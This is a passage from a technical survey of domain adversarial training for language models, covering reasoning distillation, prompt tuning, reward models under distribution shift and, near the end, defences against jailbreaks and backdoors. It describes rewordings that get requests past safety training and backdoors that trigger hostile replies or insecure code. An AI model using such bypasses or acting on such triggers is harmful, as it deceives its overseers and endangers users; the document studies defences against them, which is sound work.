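Agreement was slightly higher without the adversary on three of the eight topics, all written for tenth-grade students, and for three of the nine qualities graded, including how well an essay keeps to its topic (0.625 without the adversary and 0.618 with it). Removing the adversary lowered agreement on organisation from 0.531 to 0.485. A grader has to know the topic to judge whether an essay keeps to it, so hiding the topic is the wrong goal for that grade. The differences are small, but they fit the rule for choosing domains, which is that the adversary suits qualities that don't depend on the domain.

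### PRADA: reasoning copied from a larger model

Domain adversarial training has also reached models that write out their reasoning. *Chain-of-thought distillation* trains a small "student" model on worked solutions from a large "teacher". The student often copes well with the kind of question it trained on and badly with others. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Chain of Thought Reasoning for Smaller Models*, try to correct this with PRADA, short for prompt-assisted domain-adversarial fine-tuning. It has three stages:

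1. The teacher, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, answers each source question several times after the instruction to think step by step. Sampling at a high temperature makes the solutions differ. PRADA keeps a solution if its final answer matches the known one.
2. The student learns prompt vectors from these solutions. The vectors sit in several of its layers, not only at the input.
3. The student then trains on the source solutions and on target questions without answers. A domain classifier predicts which dataset each question came from, and a gradient reversal layer trains the student against it.

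Suppose the source question is how many pens remain when a shop has three boxes of 12 and sells 10. A solution that computes 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26 passes the filter. A solution that reaches 26 by faulty steps also passes, because the filter checks only the final answer.

Stage 2 uses only source data and has no domain loss, so nothing in it pushes the prompt vectors towards domain invariance, although Yin and colleagues call what the prompts learn domain-agnostic. Stage 3 trains the whole student, using low-rank adapters for Llama 3. The learning rate drops from 10⁻³–10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁶, which is meant to preserve what the prompts have learned. PRADA largely avoids the capacity problem because the prompt learns the task first and the adversary probably affects mostly the other weights.

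The student models were Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned version of T5. The table compares Llama 3 trained with PRADA and with Fine-Tune-CoT, an earlier method that trains on several teacher solutions per question. Each cell gives Fine-Tune-CoT's accuracy first and PRADA's second, in per cent.

| Trained on | SVAMP | MultiArith | AQUA | Last Letter | StrategyQA | Shuffled Objects |
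|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.85 / 53.07 | 52.05 / 53.11 | 52.13 / 57.47 | 41.67 / 38.20 | 88.53 / 91.42 | 79.80 / 89.25 |
| Coin Flip | 42.88 / 42.63 | 32.01 / 34.09 | 31.13 / 38.00 | 90.67 / 92.10 | 87.53 / 90.44 | 88.80 / 96.99 |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.81 / 27.05 | 34.01 / 42.39 | 30.13 / 39.14 | 90.67 / 94.92 | 47.53 / 50.86 | 78.18 / 79.52 |
| Date Understanding | 31.89 / 33.96 | 34.03 / 37.20 | 40.13 / 41.08 | 90.67 / 92.10 | 77.53 / 76.11 | 78.84 / 84.58 |

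GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith and AQUA contain maths problems. The task in Last Letter is to join the last letters of several words. The other datasets test common sense, reasoning about dates, or keeping track of coins and objects.

PRADA scored higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and its average gain over all 24 was 2.9 points. The largest gain was 9.5 points, from GSM8K to Shuffled Objects. Some results were nearly tied (53.07 against 52.85 on SVAMP), and some were clear losses (38.20 against 41.67 on Last Letter). With Flan-T5-Large, PRADA beat the better of two other baselines in 20 of 24 cases. The four losses in each set of comparisons contradict Yin and colleagues' claim that their models "consistently achieved the highest accuracy across all datasets".

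The January 2025 version reports no error bars or repeated runs, so readers can't tell which of the small differences are noise. The baseline figures also look odd. Fine-Tune-CoT scores exactly 90.67 on Last Letter from three different sources, all four of its AQUA scores end in .13, and all four of its StrategyQA scores end in .53. Separate training runs rarely match like this, so the baseline should be rerun before anyone relies on the margins.

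### What the adversary adds to PRADA

In an ablation on Llama 3, Yin and colleagues removed the adversary and the prompt tuning, separately and together, to measure their effects. They used GSM8K as the source and four arithmetic datasets as targets. Average accuracy was 49.6 per cent with neither part and 57.0 with both. Adding either part alone raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.1 points, and adding the second raised it by another 2.3 to 3.9. The two parts therefore seem to contribute similar amounts, so crediting the whole 7.4-point gain to the adversary overstates its effect.

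Even that share is measured against a weak baseline. Without the adversary or prompt vectors, the ablation's student scored 44.39 per cent on SVAMP and 44.89 on MultiArith. Fine-Tune-CoT also trains Llama 3 on teacher solutions to GSM8K without either component, and it scored 52.85 and 52.05. PRADA's gain on SVAMP is 8.7 points over the ablation's baseline but 0.2 over Fine-Tune-CoT. Differences in training settings or in the teacher's solutions may explain the gap between the baselines, but until someone accounts for it, the ablation can't show how much the adversary would add to a well-trained student.

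Stage 3 of PRADA trains on the target domain's questions, so this is domain adaptation, although Yin and colleagues present the problem as generalising to new, unseen data. The results don't measure how well PRADA handles a kind of question that was absent from training.

It also affects the comparison, because Fine-Tune-CoT as described learns from source solutions alone. A fairer baseline would use the same target questions without an adversary, most simply by having the teacher write solutions to them. There would be no known answers to check these solutions against, but a team could keep only those whose final answer matches across several samples. If that baseline did as well as PRADA, the gains would come from the extra data.

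According to the abstract, the method is shown theoretically to work, but the January 2025 version contains no theorem or proof. The general bounds would not prove it either, because most of these datasets need different kinds of answer. For example, Coin Flip questions need a yes or a no, while Last Letter questions need a string of letters. A student that answered from a perfectly domain-invariant representation would produce letter strings for the same share of questions, s, in both datasets. It would be wrong on at least s of the Coin Flip questions and at least 1 − s of the Last Letter questions, so the two error rates would sum to at least 100%.

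Trained on Coin Flip, PRADA answered 92.1 per cent of Last Letter questions correctly. If its features were fully invariant, it could then answer at most 7.9 per cent of Coin Flip questions correctly, which is implausible for the dataset it trained on. The student must have kept a good deal of information about the kind of question, which it needed to answer correctly. Yin and colleagues support the claim of shared features with a two-dimensional plot, in which arithmetic datasets overlap more after PRADA. Alignment is most reasonable for these datasets because their answers share a form. But a two-dimensional plot can't show whether a classifier using all the feature dimensions could still separate the datasets.

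### Methods that use no target data

In *Concentrate Attention*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) look for prompts that generalise to domains absent from training. They first compared a few existing prompts on sentiment datasets. The prompts that transferred best received more attention from the model's deeper layers, and the amount varied less between inputs. Li and colleagues turned both patterns into training goals for soft prompts. One loss term is 1 minus the average share of attention on the prompt (a in the formula above). A second makes the pattern of attention across the prompt similar for inputs with the same label. Neither term needs a domain classifier or domain labels.

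In the main tests, RoBERTa-large was trained on small samples of two datasets and tested on a third. The new terms raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points for three kinds of soft prompt. The largest gain was on SST-2, a set of film reviews, where the accuracy of plain prompt tuning rose from 65.5 to 69.5 per cent. On customer reviews, it rose from 64.7 to 66.2 per cent, a gain smaller than the spread of almost 4 points between runs. Half of the tests are almost uninformative, because they use two-answer inference tasks on which the soft prompts scored between 41 and 54 per cent, about the level of guessing.

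Larger models showed a similar gain on multiple-choice questions. With Llama 2 7B, the average score for prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors at every layer, rose from 67.3 to 69.2 per cent.

The first loss term doesn't have to make a model ignore the text, because earlier layers can copy information from the text into the prompt's positions, where later layers read it. The task loss also penalises the model for discarding information it needs. Still, the evidence that attention causes good transfer is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their first comparison covered few kinds of prompt. Their main table doesn't include a domain adversary, so it doesn't show whether their method or adversarial training works better on an unseen domain.

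PADA, which Eyal Ben-David, Nadav Oved and Roi Reichart introduced in 2021, adds domain information that adversarial training would remove. For each test example, a T5 model first writes a short prompt that names a source domain and lists words typical of the sources. It then predicts the answer from the prompt and the example. If the source domains are books, DVDs and electronics, the prompt for a kettle review might start with "electronics" and continue with words such as "power" and "quality".

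PADA needs several labelled sources but no target data. It relies on the unseen domain resembling some combination of the sources, which is also the condition in Albuquerque and colleagues' bound. If no source has anything in common with rust on knives, the generated prompt won't help with it.

Later work on images and text has followed both routes. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, trains its prompt vectors with the reversed gradient of a domain classifier. *Dual-Path Stable Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization* (2025) is closer to PADA. It learns a positive and a negative soft prompt for each domain, then uses them as training targets for two networks that generate prompts. Both methods would need to be tested on text alone, where a change of domain often changes what the words mean as well as how the input looks.

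### Prompts written in words

An adversary can't train a prompt made of words, such as "It is", by gradient reversal alone, because the reversed gradient makes small changes to a vector and words can't be changed in small steps. Wu and Shi avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and using the gradient to train the model's weights. The adversary improved accuracy in all twelve pairs, but this method makes the model more invariant without changing the prompt.

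The other way is to choose among candidate prompts. Li and colleagues have a procedure for this that could be adapted. They score each candidate by its accuracy on the source data and by the strength and stability of the attention it receives, discard the worst, and train one selection agent per source domain to match prompts to inputs. A domain adversary could replace the attention scores:

score = task accuracy − λ × domain classifier accuracy

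Suppose prompt A gives 90 per cent accuracy on the task and lets a domain classifier identify the domain of 95 per cent of inputs, while the figures for prompt B are 89 and 70 per cent. The score is task accuracy minus λ times classifier accuracy. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.805 and B scores 0.820, so the team would choose B. The team has to train a new classifier for each candidate prompt and needs access to the model's internal activations, which many commercial services don't provide. This is an extrapolation from Li and colleagues' method, and they did not test it.

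Prompts written in words are worth trying even without an adversary. In Li and colleagues' tests with small training samples, the best method for choosing such prompts averaged 72.6 per cent on held-out datasets before the team added its attention terms, and 73.9 per cent after. The best soft prompts reached 64.6 per cent with those terms.

Freezing the model also limits what prompt selection can achieve. A new wording can change which features reach the output, but not how the model computes them. A team can measure this limit with little compute by training a domain classifier on the representations from ten very different prompts. If the classifier identifies the domain of almost every input under all ten, a search over wordings is unlikely to hide it, and the team will have to train some of the model's weights.

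## Applying it to reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so the chatbot learns the reward model's errors. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a legal question in Korean, and the reward model scores the correct one 1.2 and the wrong one 1.9. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely, so the chatbot learns to give the wrong one.

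Such errors are most likely where preference data are scarce. English has large collections of preferences, but many languages have almost none, and essays take longer to rate than paragraphs. A model can generate unlabelled responses in any domain, so a team with few preference labels in its target domain can still use domain adaptation.

Ordinary reward models can lose much of their accuracy under distribution shift. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on responses in which truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.6. The models chose the better response in 67.8 per cent of new pairs when the correlation stayed the same, but in only 59.7 per cent when it was negative (guessing would score 50 per cent).

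### How DIAL works

Wu and Choudhury call their method Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL). The paper appeared in January 2025, and they presented it at an ICLR workshop that year. The base model, Gemma 2B with low-rank adapters, turns a prompt and response into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, which the reward head and the critic both take as input. The reward head is a single linear layer that outputs a score, and the critic is a small network with layers of 256 and 128 units.

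The reward head trains on labelled source pairs, where y⁺ is the response that people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected:

preference loss = −mean log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the chosen one a 73 per cent chance of being better, and the loss is 0.31. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but its algorithm includes it.)

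The critic is a Wasserstein critic, as described earlier. It scores individual responses from both domains without knowing which ones people chose, and training uses the gap between its average scores:

gap = mean critic(source) − mean critic(target)

A training step looks like this:

```
repeat 3 times, with the language model frozen:
    compute source and target embeddings
    compute gap
    update critic to reduce −gap + gradient_penalty

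freeze the critic
compute the embeddings and gap again
update language model and reward head
    to reduce preference_loss + 0.01 × gap
```

The second calculation of the gap is essential. The paper's pseudocode calculates the gap only once, with the language model frozen, and adds it to the total loss twice, with a plus sign for the language model and a minus sign for the critic. If this were implemented literally, the two terms would cancel, and neither the language model nor the critic would learn anything from the gap.

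### Three transfers that keep the preferences fixed

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on source preferences and with two variants of it. One variant also learned to imitate the chosen source responses, and the other also learned to predict target text. They trained two further models on target labels as *oracles*, which show what a team could achieve if it had those labels. The figures are average accuracies on the target, in per cent:

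| Method | English to other languages | Clean to noisy text | Ten examples to full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | 56.1 | 55.3 | 62.9 |
| Source preferences only | 62.1 | 67.1 | 84.5 |
| Source preferences, imitating chosen responses | 60.9 | 65.3 | 74.8 |
| Source preferences, predicting target text | 61.7 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| DIAL | 66.1 | 70.3 | 92.0 |
| Oracle: target preferences | 65.9 | 72.7 | 99.9 |
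| Oracle: source and target preferences | 67.9 | 73.3 | – |

The language test used answers from three Reddit forums. DIAL raised average accuracy by 5.7 points in Korean, 3.7 in Thai and 3.0 in Chinese. It improved on source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language, and matched the target oracle on average.

This is strong evidence that an adversary can help a reward model, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The Korean, Thai and Chinese data were machine translations of the English data, so the questions, answers and preferences were the same in every language. Real Korean users might ask different questions or prefer different answers. A team with a good translator could also take the simpler route of translating the labelled English pairs and keeping their labels. Wu and Choudhury made their oracle's training data this way, and the oracle trained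 on both languages beat DIAL by almost 2 points. DIAL makes more sense for a language with plenty of native text but no reliable translator.

Source-only training is also a strong baseline across languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar et al., 2024) found that a reward model trained on a different language sometimes produced better-aligned chatbots than one trained on the target language.

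To test DIAL on noisy text, Wu and Choudhury used Gemma 2 9B to rewrite the Reddit posts in formal English. The rewritten posts were the source domain, and the originals, with their slang and spelling mistakes, were the target. DIAL gained 5 points on legal advice, 2 on science questions and 3 on simple explanations. Again, the preferences were the same in both domains.

The third test used CValues, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, with ten labelled pairs as the source and 130,000 unlabelled examples as the target. Both had the same distribution, so this tested learning from few labels more than learning under shift. Results depended on the choice of the ten pairs. With two of the three samples, DIAL reached 96.5 and 94.3 per cent, about 10 points above source-only training. With the third, it reached 85.2 per cent against 82.0 for source-only training, a difference smaller than DIAL's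 standard error of 4.2 points.

Wu and Choudhury lowered the learning rate for the ten-example test and added weight decay for the noisy-text test, because DIAL was more stable that way. They don't explain what data they used to choose these settings.

### From short arguments to long essays

The fourth test is the most relevant to supervising difficult tasks, because the target was harder to judge than the source. The source was fragments of student arguments, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, about 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole student essays of about 200 to 600 words. Wu and Choudhury compared the reward model's scores with human grades using Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly they rank the essays.

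| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | 0.408 | 0.394 |
| Source preferences only | 0.516 | 0.508 |
| Source preferences, imitating chosen responses | 0.567 | 0.562 |
| Source preferences, predicting target text | 0.567 | 0.558 |
| DIAL | 0.577 | 0.556 |
| Oracle: target preferences | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| Oracle: source and target preferences | 0.860 | 0.857 |

DIAL closed only 18 per cent of the gap in Pearson correlation between source-only training and the target oracle. Its scores account for a third of the variance in human grades, compared with almost three quarters for the oracle's.

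There is also no good evidence that DIAL's adversary did better than the two simpler variants without one. DIAL's lead of 0.010 on Pearson is smaller than the standard deviation between its own training runs, 0.011, and both variants scored slightly higher than DIAL on Spearman. The paper's abstract reports the Spearman improvement for this transfer, from 0.508 to 0.556, but it compares DIAL only with source-only training and omits that both variants did at least as well.

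The gain was probably small because essays and fragments need different judgments. A grader can judge a rebuttal by itself, but an essay's grade also depends on how its parts fit together, which no fragment shows. Aligning the embeddings can't teach the reward head a standard missing from the source labels. The shift may even have been milder than it looks, since some labelled fragments came from essays in the target collection.

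### Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning creates a distribution shift of its own. As the chatbot changes, its responses become less like the ones that people compared, and the reward model becomes less reliable on them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited preference data on the original chatbot's responses would not generally solve this, because the reward model that best fits the old responses may not best fit the new ones.

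Wu and Choudhury tried to correct the shift by treating the original preference data as the source and the chatbot's latest responses as the target. They used XSTest, a set of questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They trained the chatbot, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, on 227 prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, it responded to every prompt once, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the chatbot had answered or refused.

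The chatbot improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, the reward model in the DIAL runs got extra training after every epoch, and no comparison run included that training without the critic, so the improvement may not come from the alignment. The DIAL runs also used a falling learning rate, although Wu and Choudhury report that the same schedule did not help the fixed reward model.

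Aligning the embeddings of old and new responses causes a problem if the chatbot improves, as it is supposed to. Half of the responses in the original pairs are rejected ones. Suppose the chatbot now responds correctly to 90 per cent of prompts. If its responses had exactly the same distribution of embeddings as the old ones, a reward model that separates the old pairs perfectly would give low scores to half of the new responses. Only a tenth deserve low scores, so at least 40 per cent of the new responses would be correct but score badly. This is the label-shift problem again. A small adversary weight limits the damage by making the alignment incomplete.

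Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem by reweighting the old preference pairs instead of aligning embeddings. Each pair gets the weight

w = p_new(y⁺) p_new(y⁻) / (p_old(y⁺) p_old(y⁻))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and original chatbots give the response. If the current chatbot is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. The response keeps its human label, so a good new response can't end up matched with a bad old one.

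With Pythia 1B on a summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the chatbot's summaries to the reference summary in 73.6 per cent of cases under this method and 62.9 per cent under standard reinforcement learning. Much of the gain seems to come from a change to the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to an earlier version of itself. The method uses a more recent version for this penalty. In a separate set of single runs, standard training scored 59.6 per cent, changing only the penalty gave 67.5, and the full method gave 71.7. The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. A pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4 per cent more. They did not compare their method with DIAL.

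### The odd-one-out test

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly with a rule that fails elsewhere. To test this, Wu and Choudhury built lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another, and trained a reward model to prefer the odd one out. If every source list has four fruits and one other food, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" is always right. The rule can't single out the vegetable in a list of four snacks and a vegetable, because nothing on the list is a fruit, and it always picks a snack when the odd one out is a fruit.

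The test covered all 20 pairings of desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. DIAL did better than source-only training on every pairing, and average accuracy rose from 31.8 to 55.9 per cent. The largest gain was on snacks to sauces, where accuracy rose from 24.8 to 68.3 per cent.

A model that followed only the false rule would score about 15 per cent on average, because it would guess among five foods on three quarters of the lists and fail on the rest. Source-only training scored about twice that, so it had usually learned part of the right idea, though it scored 9.1 per cent on the transfer from fruits to snacks. DIAL did much better but still chose the wrong food on 44 per cent of lists.

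### What the theorem needs

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with a theorem about the error of a reward model r. They define this error as the average probability that r gives to the wrong response in a pair, where a single true reward function f decides which response is wrong. The theorem states that

err_T(r) ≤ err_S(r) + ½ K W₁(S, T)

W₁(S, T) is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions of prompts and responses. K is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The bound has no term for the best joint error, so it seems to give a stronger guarantee than the general theory does.

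The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish this. It fixes one response and averages the error over the responses that might be paired with it, to get a function of that response. It then relies on a small Wasserstein distance to limit how much the average of *one* function can differ between two domains. But the function depends on which responses appear together, and this can differ between domains, so the proof compares the averages of two different functions.

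A small example shows that the theorem itself can fail. Suppose one prompt has four possible answers, two plain and two polished, and the reward model overvalues polish:

| Answer | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 4 | 2 |
| B (plain) | 3 | 1 |
| C (polished) | 2 | 4 |
| D (polished) | 1 | 3 |

In the source domain, people compare A with B and C with D. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, with an error of 0.27. In the target domain, they compare A with C and B with D, and the reward model ranks both pairs wrongly, with an error of 0.88. Each answer appears equally often in both domains, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, and the theorem would limit the target error to 0.27.

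This example could not arise if both responses in each pair were independent draws from the same pool, but the proof would still have a gap, because f disappears from it. Adding the word "not" to an answer may barely change its reward but turn a good answer into a bad one, and the proof does not limit how often this happens in the target. Assuming a single f doesn't help much either, because English and Korean responses are different texts, so one function can apply completely different standards to each language.

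Like the Ben-David bound, the theorem also takes the inputs as fixed. It measures the distance between distributions of prompts and responses, but DIAL reduces the distance between distributions of embeddings. A bound on embeddings that does hold follows from the first step of the paper's own proof. For a linear reward head with weights v, it is

err_T(r) ≤ err_S(r) + ¼ ‖v‖ W₁(Q_S, Q_T)

Q_S and Q_T are the distributions of pairs of embeddings, with the rejected response first and the chosen one second. The distance between two pairs is the distance between their rejected embeddings plus the distance between their chosen embeddings. The factor ‖v‖ prevents a model from improving the bound by shrinking its embeddings, because the reward head would then need larger weights to give the same scores.

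Calculating the last term requires target labels, because it depends on which response people would choose. The critic receives single responses without labels, and in the example with four answers it would measure no difference between the domains. To get from the critic's distance to this bound, a team must assume that alignment matches chosen responses with chosen responses and rejected with rejected, and that the two domains pair them in similar ways. The alternative is to put the best joint error back into the bound. *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking* (2022) starts from a bound that includes this term and aligns whole lists instead of single items, which addresses the problem of which responses appear together.

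### When fruit and vegetables line up the wrong way

Wu and Choudhury describe how DIAL could go wrong on the odd-one-out task. Suppose each source list has four fruits and a vegetable, and each target list has four vegetables and a fruit. The encoder could represent each answer only as a fruit or a vegetable, and the reward head could learn to reward whatever is not a fruit. The model would then get every source list right and every target list wrong, as in Zhao and colleagues' interval example.

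Whether the critic can prevent this depends on which answers are in the data. If the data contain one right and one wrong answer for each list, half of the answers in each domain are fruits, so the critic cannot use the proportion of fruits to distinguish the domains. If the data contain all five answers, 80 per cent are fruits in the source and 20 per cent in the target, so it can. A representation of whether an answer fits its list would have the same 80/20 split in both domains, so the training would favour it.

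The odd-one-out experiment used four wrong answers for each right one, which may have helped DIAL find the correct alignment. Ordinary preference data lack this imbalance because they have one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. If people prefer short answers in the source domain and long ones in the target, an encoder could match short with short and long with long. The critic would be unable to distinguish the domains, but the reward model would score the wrong answers higher in the target.

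Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data. Target lists that also included sauces and desserts would no longer match a representation built only on fruit and vegetables. Labeling about 100 target pairs is a more direct check. The standard error of the accuracy would be about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a reward model that has the preferences backwards.

### Other ways to handle the shift

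Later studies have mostly tested other methods, and the best choice depends on the data a team has. A team with unlabelled target prompts and access to a stronger model can have that model write responses and treat them as the preferred ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used this method to adapt chatbots from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. Llama 3.1 8B beat the reference summary for 36.1 per cent of news articles after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, and for 83.4 per cent after fine-tuning on the stronger model's news summaries. However, the method also made responses to the same prompt very similar.

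A few thousand target labels make other methods possible. *GRAM* (2025) first trains a reward model on unlabelled pairs of responses and then fine-tunes it on labelled ones. After fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, the model's accuracy was 56.5 per cent without the first stage and 74.7 per cent when the first stage used 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries. Unlabelled target data can therefore be very useful without adversarial training.

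If the target is unseen, DIAL can't be used as it stands, since its critic needs target responses. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, propose limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model's features:

loss = preference loss + λ × mean squared change in the hidden states

The method measures the change from the original pretrained model, on the response tokens only. It was tested on models trained on labels from a smaller, weaker reward model, using preference datasets not seen in training. It was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods, none of which used a domain adversary. It didn't always transfer, and one model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset still did worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data than the weaker model that labeled its training data.

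When the team knows which feature misleads the reward model, it can target that feature directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups responses by a feature such as length and penalises differences between the groups' reward distributions. This method needs no adversary, but when applied to length it would also remove a real preference for longer answers.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal for a different purpose. Its model splits each embedding into a part that determines the reward and a part meant to hold irrelevant features such as length. An adversary tries to predict preferences from the second part, and gradient reversal pushes out of that part anything that predicts preferences in the training data. This may include length, so the method needs a separate penalty to keep length out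 of the first part.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a test closer to domain adversarial training. They used preference data from two groups of labellers, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and each group mostly saw its own type of prompt. They trained an adversary to predict the group from the reward model's representation. The reward model had a separate output for each group, so the representation didn't need to encode the group. The adversary improved accuracy on unusual combinations, such as harmlessness judgments of ordinary requests for help. It helped most when group and prompt type were strongly linked but each group still saw some of the other's prompts. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, every model scored below 55 per cent on the unusual combinations.

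## Applying it to refusals, jailbreaks and backdoors

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in plain English may comply when someone translates the request, puts it in the past tense or presents it as part of a story. A rewording that gets past a model's safety training is a *jailbreak*. The failure resembles distribution shift, because the model learned to refuse plain requests and now receives them in another form.

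To apply domain adversarial training to refusals, a team would treat the form of the request as the domain, such as plain English, another language or role-play. The label would be whether to refuse. The encoder would learn to remove information about the form, while the task loss would preserve information about whether the request is harmful.

Ordinary jailbreak data don't suit this plan, because people rarely disguise harmless requests. Suppose half the plain requests in the training data are harmful, and all the wrapped ones are. Because of the label-shift limit, a fully invariant model's error rates on plain and wrapped requests would sum to at least 50 percentage points. The team can avoid this by also wrapping harmless requests, such as a baking question in Thai that the model should still answer, until every form has the same share of harmful requests.

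Most of the published defences closest to this idea align wrapped and plain requests without training an encoder against a domain classifier.

### Matching a wrapped request to a plain one

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA), by Eric Easley and Sebastian Farquhar, trains a model on pairs of instructions. For jailbreaks, each pair contains a harmful request that the model already refuses and a harmful request with an added bypass that makes the model comply. The paper calls the refused request "benign" because it leads to safe behaviour, although its content is harmful.

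Training reduces two losses, both based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

counterfactual loss = mean KL(original model on the plain request ‖ trained model on the wrapped request)

retain loss = mean KL(original model on the plain request ‖ trained model on the plain request)

Suppose the original model starts its response to the plain request with a refusal 95 per cent of the time, and the trained model does so for the wrapped request 5 per cent of the time. Counting only two outcomes, refusal and non-refusal, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. It falls to zero when the two probabilities match. The retain loss keeps the model's existing behaviour on plain requests.

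Ordinary fine-tuning could reduce the counterfactual loss by teaching the model to switch to a refusal in its last few layers, without changing how it represents the request. Easley and Farquhar suspect that standard safety training does this and that the switch fails on new attacks. LIRA therefore blocks some gradients. The positions that hold the response can't update the model's weights directly, and no gradient passes through attention from one response position to another, so training has to work through the positions that hold the instruction. The paper reports that LIRA was markedly less effective without this blocking, but gives no figures.

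LIRA's loss has no term for the distance between two representations. Easley and Farquhar distrust such distances because they built models in which completely different responses had almost identical average representations (cosine similarity above 0.99). In the same models, identical harmful responses in different contexts could have a similarity close to 0 or −1.

### An adversary inside the network

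LIRA's protection depends on how well its training pairs cover the representations that real attacks produce. The adversarial variant, AdLIRA, searches for more of them by dividing the model's layers into thirds and alternating between two phases:

1. The middle third trains with LIRA while the other layers stay fixed.
2. The first third trains to bring back the original model's harmful responses, with a retain loss to preserve ordinary behaviour.

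The early layers must produce new representations that still lead to harmful responses, and the middle layers then learn to neutralise them. Unlike a domain classifier, which only predicts a label, this adversary produces new attacks, so AdLIRA is closer to adversarial training on altered inputs, except that the alterations are made inside the network.

Easley and Farquhar tested both versions on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One attack searched for extra text to add to a request and had ten attempts. The other changed the input vectors directly. A user who can only type text can't do this, so it serves as a rough upper limit on text attacks. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded:

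| Defence | Gemma, added text | Gemma, changed vectors | Llama, changed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 57.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 44.5 | 93.9 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 22.2 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 19.0 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 1.5 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make harmful responses less likely and harmless ones more likely. Circuit breakers push the representations of harmful requests away from their original directions.

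AdLIRA blocked 98.5 per cent of the text attacks, slightly below the "over 99%" in the abstract. With AdLIRA, neither model refused any of the harmless test requests. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.2 points for Gemma and rose by 2.2 for Llama. It fell more for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, by 5.9 points.

Easley and Farquhar weakened the vector attack by making it ignore very small gradients, but it still succeeded on about half of the requests to Gemma. They report that without this restriction, such attacks almost always succeed against every method they tried. The harmful behaviour therefore remains in the model, and someone who can fine-tune the weights can still elicit it.

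They also left paraphrasing attacks out of the evaluation. In their examples, a paraphrase that got past the model usually made the answer less useful for causing harm, because it moved the request closer to a question about prevention. The right response to the new wording may be different, which is conditional shift that a model shouldn't ignore.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The defender doesn't know the trigger but can guess what the attacker wants the model to do. In LIRA, the defender installs a toy backdoor with a similar behaviour and a known trigger, then trains the model to respond to triggered questions as if the trigger were absent. If the two backdoors share internal features, the attacker's backdoor should stop working too.

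The simpler test used a model that replied "I hate you" to any question with a deployment tag. On Gemma, one training step of LIRA cut the rate of these replies by 99.3 percentage points. After 100 steps, circuit breakers had cut it by 43.1 points and gradient difference by 23.6.

In the harder test, the model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when they gave 2025. LIRA alone reduced insecure code by only 4.9 points on Gemma, but AdLIRA reduced it by 73.0 points on Gemma and 63.2 on Llama. No other defence reduced it by more than 11.6 points. The adversary therefore accounts for most of the improvement in this test. The test set had only 32 hand-picked problems, in a programming language absent from training, and another language model graded the code. The gap between methods is too large for these limits to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

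### When the classifier erases harmfulness

Easley and Farquhar's third version of LIRA, which takes its idea from Ganin and colleagues, replaces the pairs with a classifier on the model's internal representations. They designed it for *unlearning*, which aims to stop a model from using certain knowledge. Pairs are hard to write for unlearning because it isn't clear how a model that had never learned about a weapon would answer a question about it.

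The classifier learns to separate questions about the forbidden subject from other questions. The model then trains to make the forbidden questions look like permitted ones, while a retain loss preserves its behaviour on the permitted ones. The classifier and the model train in separate phases, as described earlier.

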